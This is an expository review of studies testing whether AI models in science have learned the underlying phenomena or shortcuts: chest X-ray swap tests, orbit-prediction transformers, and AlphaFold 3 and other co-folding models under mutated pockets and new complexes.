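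A model can use a medical image and still get help from the text of the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, still well above the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. It had apparently been relying on the particular combination of options, or on having seen the published question in training.

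The models themselves often fail to detect that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked models questions such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, without attaching an image. The models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time on average. In a separate test with 200 repeats per type of scan, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer. The prompts in that test falsely stated that there was an attachment, but a failed upload could create the same situation in a hospital. The invented descriptions also read like real ones, so a model's description of an X-ray is poor evidence that it used the X-ray.

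A model may behave differently when the image is removed than it does in normal use, so Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones, although some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

### Swapping one patient for another

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger replacement test on eight open-weight systems. The test used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,852 of which ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present in a chest X-ray. Five systems take images and text, two take only text, and one takes only images. The image-only system consists of an image encoder, RAD-DINO, and a simple classifier for each finding.

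The researchers kept the question and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In a same-label swap, both patients have the finding or both lack it, so the correct answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, only one of them has it, so the correct answer reverses. Among the questions that a system had originally answered correctly, they measured two rates:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
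- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage of answers that change after an opposite-label swap.

An answer may change simply because the picture is different, so the researchers subtract the changes that occur when the label stays the same. They call the result the swap specificity premium (SSP):

SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Gemma-4-26B changed 22.3% of its answers when it should have kept them (a UAR of 77.7) and 53.6% when it should have changed them (an OFR of 53.6), a difference of 31.3 points. The paper reports an SSP of 30.9 because it includes only questions that the model answered under both swaps.

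The two rates also measure accuracy on the replacement X-rays, because the correct response is to keep the answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap. Gemma was therefore right on about (77.7 + 53.6) / 2 = 65.7% of them. A system that ignores the image or answers at random is right on 50% and has an SSP of 0, while a perfect reader has an SSP of 100.

| System | Input | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy on all its questions |
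|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Image | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and text | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and text | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and text | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and text | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Text | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3% |
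| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7% |

Lotfinia and colleagues divide the systems into three groups. The top four use the image. Mistral is unstable, since its answers change about as often when the label stays the same as when it reverses. The bottom three don't use the image, two of them because they never receive one. The third, LLaVA-Med, is a medical model that receives the X-ray but answered "yes" to every question. The groups were the same on a second set of 1,380 questions with X-rays from another hospital.

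Accuracy alone does not show whether a model used the X-ray. MedGemma-27B-text, which was given no X-rays, scored higher than two systems that were. On 452 questions in which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma, because it nearly always answered "yes" when asked about a finding. On questions whose answers depended on the X-ray, Gemma scored 10.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B-text in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases.

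The systems that used the image still kept 40% to 52% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. A system that reads X-rays poorly will often miss that the finding has appeared or disappeared, even if it relies only on the image. RAD-DINO, which receives no text, also kept 40%, so a kept answer is not enough to show that a system relied on the text.

A positive SSP also does not show that a system detected the disease. The researchers matched the replacement X-rays on one finding only, so the original and the replacement could differ in other diseases, medical devices and how the technician took the picture. A network that learned to detect chest tubes would do well on the swap test for pneumothorax. With only replacements taken from the same direction as the original, the SSP of the four image users ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 for all replacements. The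 direction of the X-ray beam therefore can't explain the whole result, but tubes and other signs of serious illness might still contribute.

How much the models used the image also depended on the finding. The four models that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and about consolidation, the filling of air spaces that pneumonia causes. Three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

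### Covering the disease

For the 452 questions where the finding was present, radiologists had drawn a box around the visible evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out this region and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out an equal area elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

| System | Answers changed, marked region covered | Answers changed, other region covered |
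|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Covering the marked region had more effect than covering the other region for all four systems, though only slightly more for Qwen and RAD-DINO. Most answers stayed the same even when the box covered the evidence, but this was also true of two radiologists who took the same test on 100 of these X-rays. One radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers when the marked region was covered, and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that used the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%.

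People can have good reasons to keep a correct answer when a box covers part of the X-ray. Some diseases affect both lungs, and an enlarged heart can remain obvious outside the box. One radiologist also judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes accurately covered the main location of the finding. On those 50, this radiologist changed 62.2% of correct answers and the other changed 24.4%. The three models changed 18.9% to 35.9%, about as much as the second radiologist and much less than the first.

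The systems' confidence did not help identify answers that depended on the marked region. Qwen's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 93.5% for those that stayed the same. Borderline answers are probably easier to change, so this difference does not show that relying on the right region made the model less certain.

The radiologists were better than the systems at ordinary reading. On 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without it, the two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%. The systems that used the image reported a finding in 40% to 49% of the X-rays without one. The ranking reversed on another set of 80 X-rays, all with the finding. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes", and the majority answer of three radiologists scored 76.3%.

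The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, who saw the X-rays at more than twice the resolution in each direction. The answers counted as correct came from software that extracts findings from radiology reports, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The systems also had to answer "yes" or "no", whereas hospitals would mostly use them to write reports. All eight systems were open-weight, and the strongest proprietary models could do much better. The swaps require only a model's answers, so anyone with access to a proprietary model could run them on it.

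### A test on consecutive patients

Medical imaging AI has sometimes performed well outside benchmarks. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of PulmoFoundation, which analyses microscope slides of lung tissue rather than X-rays. The study included all 1,357 eligible patients at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou between October 2024 and November 2025. The researchers recorded the model's predictions before the final diagnosis and did not retrain it during the study.

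Across 11 tasks, the average AUC was 0.923. The AUC for telling benign from malignant tissue in biopsies was 0.992, compared with 0.970 in the earlier test on stored slides from the same hospital. Biopsy slides contain much of the evidence pathologists use to diagnose cancer, whereas a pale patch in an X-ray has many possible causes. High accuracy is therefore less surprising here, though it does not show which features the model used.

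The prospective study did not test the model at a new hospital, because the same hospital had supplied slides for developing it. Guo and colleagues tested that separately with stored slides from eight other institutions. The AUC for distinguishing benign from malignant biopsies was 0.916 at another hospital, somewhat lower than at the original one, while scores on some other tasks were higher elsewhere. A model that mainly recognised the original hospital would probably not do this well.

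The researchers also estimated that 68.8% of biopsies could skip a second pathologist's review, because the model had confidently called them malignant and was right every time. That figure needs checking on new patients because, although the researchers had fixed the required precision in advance, they used the same patients to choose the score threshold that achieved it.

In a separate randomised trial, eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model's help, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with help and 83.2% without it. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. They were also wrong without help in 81 of those 93, so the model's help led them from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one only 12 times.

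Prospective studies that measure patients' outcomes are still scarce, and *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this lack among the main obstacles to clinical use. Guo and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy, so their study does not show whether patients fared better.

PulmoFoundation's largest reported drop was in predicting from the original tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its AUC fell from 0.975 on stored slides to 0.849 on the consecutive patients. The model predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients whose nodes were clear, often because the original tumour looked aggressive. Aggressive tumours are more likely to spread, but a slide of the tumour does not show whether it has spread, so a pathologist examines the lymph nodes to find out.

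## Does accurate prediction in physics and chemistry mean the model has learned the science?

Orbits allow a sharper test of what a model has learned than X-rays do, because physicists know the law that governs orbits and can compare the model's answers with it. No equation specifies what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so researchers have to infer from a model's errors which features it relies on. The binding of a drug to a protein is more complicated than an orbit, but chemists understand the forces well enough to recognise an unstable arrangement of atoms.

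Astronomers could predict orbits before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This rule predicts a planet's position very precisely, but it gives no reason for the ellipse and applies to little else. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse with a law of force:

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

Here m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law accounts for tides, falling objects and planets that pull one another off course.

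A model that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's rule, something like Newton's law, or neither. AI researchers ask whether such a model has a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data, rather than of patterns in the data. For orbits, the state is the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, and the rule is Newton's law.

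### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of every body at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It had 109 million parameters, and its training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units into which a transformer's input is divided. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of what it would be if the planets were assumed to stand still.

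The researchers treated this network as a small foundation model, a model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a few new examples) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems, each with one planet. A planet's orbit does not reveal its mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a star, although the force on the heavy one is greater. The researchers therefore included two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so anyone who knows Newton's law can calculate all the other forces from one value.

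They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on the model's force predictions for five samples of these systems. It returned five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), and three did not contain the distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple predictor that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times, so the data and the search method were good enough to find it.

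Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that the forces it predicts follow no simple law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so if there is no simple pattern to find, the formula will probably be strange and vary from sample to sample.

The researchers also tested three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the 450 positions of a planet, with numbers for ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers without saying that they were forces. In one example, the number is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 astronomical units from the sun (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). By Newton's law, it should be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 25.6 units. Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three could surely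 have stated the law if asked. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. The result resembles those on birds, where models could apply more of what they had learned about a species when the prompt directed them to its traits.

### The inductive bias probe

A poor force prediction could have many causes, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test called an inductive bias probe. If a model has learned a particular world model, its inductive bias should lead it to learn new tasks in a way that is consistent with the states of that world.

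One of their examples is a piece that moves along a row of squares. It starts on square 1, and each move is left, right or stay. The model sees only the moves and learns to predict a legal next one. The table shows some histories on a row of four squares.

| Moves so far | Current square | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | Stay, right |
| Right | 2 | All three |
| Right, right, left | 2 | All three |
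| Right, right | 3 | All three |
| Right, right, right, left | 3 | All three |
| Right, right, right | 4 | Left, stay |

To run the probe, the researchers toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on 100 histories, each paired with the label of its final square, and then have it label other histories. They do this for 100 sets of coin tosses, starting from the original model each time.

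A model that keeps track of the square will give "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" the same label in every repetition, because both end on square 3. It will give "right" and "right, right" the same label only about half the time, because they end on different squares whose coin tosses agree half the time. The probe turns these two expectations into two scores:

- Respecting state: how often two histories that end on the same square get the same label.
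- Distinguishing state: one minus how often two histories that end on different squares get the same label.

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model needs to do well on both, because one that gives every history the same label respects state perfectly without distinguishing between any states.

In this example, a model can also predict legal moves without tracking the exact square. All three moves are legal on squares 2 and 3, so a model can treat those two squares as one "middle" square and never make an illegal move. It will fail when a new task gives the two squares different labels.

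With five squares, every model's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The models confused squares with the same legal moves more often than squares with different ones, which suggests they had partly learned to group squares by their legal moves.

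The results were similar for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on the moves of 20 million games nearly always predicted a legal move. But its score for respecting the state of the board was no better than an untrained network's (0.70 compared with 0.71), and its score for distinguishing boards was lower (0.62 compared with 0.84).

The network had still learned something about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned it to judge whether black or white had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier training. Predicting moves had evidently taught it much that was useful for this task. The probe uses only 100 examples at a time, so it measures how a model tends to generalise when it has little data.

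For orbits, the state is a list of masses, positions and velocities, and the new label is a weighted sum of those numbers. Here too, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Missing information could explain part of this, because the state includes the planet's mass, which the orbit does not reveal. But the result hardly changed when Vafa and colleagues used pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' movements, and supplied two of the answers for each system.

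### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, as if it were a word. A network represents each token by a list of initially random numbers, so the tokens for two neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

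It had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's true coordinate from the released model using a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to some quantity. They got an R² of about 0.86. In the model's internal map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A network with such a map can't easily calculate the distance to the sun, which it needs to calculate the force.

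They then studied the problem on simple waves in one dimension. If D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins, the error of the map was well described by

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins give a better map but less precise positions.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that, with ordinary numbers, small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers did better than bins at every training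 set size they tried.

Even then, the network did not become Newtonian. The quantities it encoded depended on its context, which is the number of past positions it could use. The table shows how well linear probes recovered two sets of quantities.

| Context | Forces | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |

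With 100 positions, a network can do what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the past path and continuing along it. With two, it has too little of the path to fit an ellipse and must work out how the planet's velocity is changing. If the interval between positions is short, Newton's laws give approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + interval² × acceleration

For example, a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration 1 too. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). The first two terms give (1.020, 0.199), where it would go if nothing pulled on it. The star's pull shifts this by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle.

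The Kepler-like network made smaller errors in its long-range predictions than the network with two positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater tolerance of noise. An error in any one of a hundred points has little effect on an ellipse fitted to them, whereas a step-by-step calculation carries each error forward. Anyone choosing between the two networks by forecasting error would choose the one that encodes forces less well, much as the museum's engineers would choose the rule that relies on the backdrop.

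Kepler's rule would even be right for these data. The planets in both sets of simulations do not pull on one another, so every orbit is an ellipse. The rule would fail for a planet with a heavy neighbour. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the mechanism would predict such unfamiliar cases better.

The network with two positions cannot estimate how hard a star is pulling if the stars' masses vary. It would need at least a third position. Every star had the same mass in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, but the masses varied tenfold in those by Vafa and colleagues. The researchers who chose to use two positions also already knew Newton's laws, so the experiment does not show that a network would discover those laws unaided.

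A linear probe can show that a network encodes a quantity, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had already made this criticism of probes in general, and it was one reason they tested how a model learns new tasks. Both of Liu and colleagues' networks encoded both sets of quantities, with an R² of at least about 0.9, so the probes alone cannot show which set the predictions depended on. To find out, researchers would have to change the encoded force and see whether the predicted orbit changes with it.

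### A drug in a ruined pocket

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. A co-folding model predicts the joint three-dimensional structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. Its inputs are the protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of the ligand, the small molecule that binds. The best-known co-folding model is AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind.

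Researchers score a prediction by its root-mean-square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom of the ligand and its position in the structure found by experiment. A result below 2 ångströms usually counts as correct. (The bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) On one common benchmark, about 81% of AlphaFold 3's predictions were correct, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

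In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether such accuracy depends on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's binding pocket attract ATP's negative charges. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its true position. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 also found the right pocket and orientation.

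The researchers then tried three changes to the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. The first replaced all of them with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of the contacts. The second replaced them with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. The third replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

With glycine, all four models left the ATP in its original position. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still kept it entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it but kept it close. With the dissimilar amino acids, the ATP again stayed in the original pocket. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

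The models had trained on the CDK2 structure, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test with a structure that none of the models had trained on, the enzyme MEK1 bound to a drug. Three of the four models placed the drug correctly, and those three still placed it in nearly the same position after every change to the pocket.

They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from CASF-2016, a standard test set. After each kind of disruption, the model still predicted more than half of the poses (positions and orientations of the ligand) that it had originally got right. Among its more confident predictions, 78% were correct for the normal proteins, and 42% to 52% still had the original pose after the disruption. AlphaFold 3 therefore changed its prediction in many cases, but in most it kept a pose that was right only for the original pocket. CASF-2016 is much older than the model's training cutoff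 in September 2021, so the model had probably trained on most of these complexes.

### Is the test fair?

One objection is that these models were not built for such proteins. They learned from structures that occur in nature or in laboratories, and a protein with 11 phenylalanines in its pocket might not fold. Another is that a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the molecule does not bind, and the old pocket may be as reasonable a place as any other.

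Masters and colleagues provided some of the evidence needed to assess these objections. They simulated how the atoms move under standard physical forces and estimated how likely the ligand was to stay in the pocket. The table compares the simulations with the models' predictions.

| Change | Chance of being bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ATP in normal CDK2 | 61% | In the pocket |
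| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% | Same position in all four models |
| Pocket filled with phenylalanine | 0% | Fully inside in two models, shifted in two |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | Still in the original pocket |
| ATP's negative charges replaced by three positive ones | 0% | Partly out in two models, little change in two |

The simulations make the glycine result weaker evidence. ATP often stayed in the pocket because it still had contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way, so a model that left it there was not obviously wrong. The other changes are much better evidence, because in those simulations ATP did not stay in the pocket at all.

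A second experiment shows why intuition is not a good enough standard. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one by one to glucose, which should make it bind less well to its enzyme. After the first one, Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket, while the other models barely moved it. They describe Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their own simulations glucose with one methyl group still had an 81% chance of being bound, compared with 91% for normal glucose. The chance fell to 6% only after the second group was added. On this evidence, Chai-1 moved the sugar out too early, and the other models were right to keep it in the pocket after the first group.

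The objection that the ligand has to go somewhere is only partly valid. The models could have placed it elsewhere on the surface, since nothing confines them to the pocket. Their confidence scores could also have dropped sharply when no good position existed, but in the larger test, about the same share of poses survived at high and low confidence. Even a model that must place the ligand should not place it on top of other atoms.

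Drug researchers rarely deal with extreme mutants, but they do deal with small changes, because viruses and tumours often become resistant through a mutation that stops a drug from binding. A model that fails to respond to 11 changes may well fail to respond to one. The insensitivity also extends beyond binding pockets. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a test in which researchers replaced 5% to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with disruptive ones, and calls AlphaFold 3's response non-physical invariance.

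The inputs probably explain part of this. Most co-folding models receive an alignment of related proteins from many species, and some receive known structures as templates. Changing 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 amino acids probably does not affect which relatives a search finds, so these inputs stay the same. The model can then place the ligand where related proteins bind similar molecules. This shortcut works very well for natural proteins, because relatives tend to bind similar molecules in the same place, but it can mislead anyone studying mutated pockets. The experiment shows that the models depend heavily on this shortcut, but not that they have learned no physics.

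### Molecules the models had not seen

Testing on new complexes avoids the problem of unnatural proteins. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark they assembled from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the models' training cutoff. They concluded that the models largely memorise ligand poses from their training data, which limits their use for designing new kinds of drug.

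Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*. Mac1 is part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. During a search for antiviral drugs, the researchers had determined the structures of 557 ligands bound to Mac1 and had not published them, so no model could have trained on them. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, and Boltz-2 predicted 52%. The figure was 41% for DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that fits a ligand into a known protein structure and scores the fit with approximate physical forces. AlphaFold 3's errors were almost unrelated to how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

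The later journal version, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, reports 551 complexes and leaves out those in which part of the ligand was hard to make out. On the remaining 489, the co-folding models put 90% to 92% of ligands in the right part of the pocket, while docking did so for 80%.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The similarity score in Runs N' Poses covers both the ligand's pose and the pocket it sits in. The Mac1 study compared only the ligands' chemical structures, and all of them bind in a pocket that the models had probably been trained on many times. Up to 326 structures of Mac1 with a ligand were public before the training cutoffs. The new ligands also fall into four main chemical families. So the models did well on new molecules in a familiar pocket, which is useful in drug development but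 easier than predicting a new pocket.

Familiarity can contribute a lot to accurate prediction. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* describes a blind challenge on another much-studied viral protein, in which several co-folding entries were right more than 80% of the time. A simple method that ignored the protein and arranged each new molecule to match the known pose of a similar one was right about 70% of the time.

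Results were worse on less familiar proteins. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets. The receptors came from families absent from the model's training data. Boltz-1x usually predicted the receptor well, but its top-ranked ligand pose was within 2.5 ångströms of the true one in only 37% of cases. When a ligand belonged in an unusual pocket, the model often put it in the usual one. Boltz-2, trained on more recent data, improved mainly on the 73 complexes that its training set included. On the other 180, the difference between the two models could have been due to chance.

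Most of these researchers work at Schrödinger, a company that sells physics-based software for the same task, and they recommend combining the two approaches. Simple memorisation does not explain their data either, because the model sometimes did well on receptors and ligands unlike any in its training data, and badly on familiar ones.

### What the pose leaves out

Even a correct pose does not mean a model has learned why the ligand binds. Some Mac1 ligands make the protein change shape. In 20 of the experimental structures, a loop near the pocket had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It often placed ligands correctly even when it got important parts of the pocket wrong. If its predicted poses depended on the details of the fit, errors in the pocket should usually have made the poses wrong too.

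A chemist also needs to know which molecules bind at all. Kim, Correy and colleagues tested how well this can be predicted, using molecules that earlier projects had selected by docking and then tried in the laboratory. Many of them had turned out not to bind. The table gives the AUC for separating binders from non-binders, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Target | Molecules tested | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
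|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score was little better than guessing at predicting which molecules bind, and slightly worse for the dopamine receptor. This is partly expected, since the score estimates whether a pose is accurate, not whether the molecule binds. Boltz-2's separate component, trained to predict how strongly a molecule binds, did about as well as docking, which is about ten thousand times faster. The comparison may favour docking, because the molecules came from docking searches.

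Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength for Mac1 correlated well with the measurements (0.6), but they were off by about 1.6 kilocalories per mole on average, compared with only 0.93 if every molecule had been assigned the average strength. After the researchers corrected Boltz-2's tendency to overestimate binding strength, its error fell to about 0.7. Its success at finding binders may also depend on their similarity to molecules in its training data, since *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that it did better on targets whose binders resembled those molecules.

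If a model had learned the science, its confidence scores would help identify which predictions are likely to fail. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined this for seven models on the Runs N' Poses benchmark, with 25 predictions for each complex. When a complex had both correct and incorrect predictions, choosing the one with the highest confidence gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. For about three-quarters of the complexes, the choice made no difference because all 25 predictions were correct or all were incorrect.

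Agreement among the 25 predictions separated correct from incorrect top predictions better than the confidence score did, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.76. But predictions can also agree on a wrong answer, which may happen when a pocket is mutated but the model's other inputs stay the same.

### Physics and memory in one model

A co-folding model normally returns a few likely structures, although real proteins keep moving and spend some of their time in rarer shapes. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) examined the rare structures that Boltz-2 can produce. Boltz-2 starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Hasyim repeatedly made small changes to the noise and accepted or rejected each new structure by a rule that makes it possible to estimate how probable even very rare structures are. Hasyim then compared the rare structures with experiments, the training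 data and energies calculated from physical forces.

The best evidence of learned physics comes from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that helps to build other proteins and switches between a compact and an open shape. Boltz-2's training data included both shapes, but the model also produced a half-open shape that was not in the data, with a probability of 0.018%. In one standard calculation, the energy has a minimum at exactly this shape, as it should if the protein can pause there. A second calculation showed only a change in the slope of the energy, so the evidence is good but incomplete.

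Boltz-2 also made sensible predictions when two ligands competed for the same pocket. When 4-FPP was the only ligand, Boltz-2 placed it in the main pocket of the protein p38α in 99.97% of structures. When Hasyim added a second ligand, Boltz-2 placed that one in the main pocket and 4-FPP in another pocket in 99.99% of structures. Memory could explain these positions, because similar structures were in the training data. But it less obviously explains the path by which 4-FPP leaves the second pocket, where the model and the energy calculation agreed on the general shape of the barrier.

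The model was much worse at estimating how often each shape occurs. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gave this a probability of 0.0025%. When EF-Tu is bound to the molecule GDP, experiments find the open shape, but Boltz-2 gave that shape a probability of 0.0009%. Hasyim interprets the general preference for crystal-like shapes as a sign of memorisation. The preference may also reflect the training data, since a crystal structure usually records one shape and not how often the protein takes others.

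Some errors concerned basic chemistry. The antibiotic aurodox has eleven carbon atoms whose attached groups can be arranged in two mirror-image ways, and changing the arrangement at any of these atoms produces a different substance. Boltz-2 typically got five of the eleven wrong, even though aurodox has only one known arrangement. Hasyim did not use an optional setting that corrects such errors, so ordinary users may see fewer of them.

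Hasyim also measured how closely each predicted pose resembled poses in the training data, for three complexes from Runs N' Poses. In the first, the correct pose was very similar to a training example, so the accurate prediction could have come from either physics or memory. In the second, Boltz-2 gave the correct pose a probability of 74% although that pose resembled nothing in the training data. In the third, every pose it produced was at least 20 ångströms from the true one and looked more like the training examples than the true pose did.

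## When a model finds a new feature, has it found something about the world?

For orbits and drug binding, researchers could compare a model's answers with a known law or a measured structure. In feature discovery they have nothing comparable to check against, because the aim is to find something nobody has described. A model that predicts well from an unfamiliar feature may have found a new property of the object, or it may have found something incidental that happens to accompany it in the data, like the black velvet backdrop.

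### From a prediction to a finding

To discover features, researchers usually train a model to predict a label, work out which features its predictions depend on, name those features, and test them outside the model.

The second step is hard because a network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and a single number may help to represent many unrelated things. A common tool for separating these things is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that approximates the list at one layer by combining a few lists from a large dictionary. It gives every dictionary item a score, sets all but the highest few scores to zero, multiplies each remaining item by its score, and adds the results. Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the original list. Since only a few items can be active at once, many of them come to respond to one recognisable feature each.

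Training rewards the autoencoder only for reproducing the model's activity, so if the model relies on the velvet, a good autoencoder will have an item for velvet.

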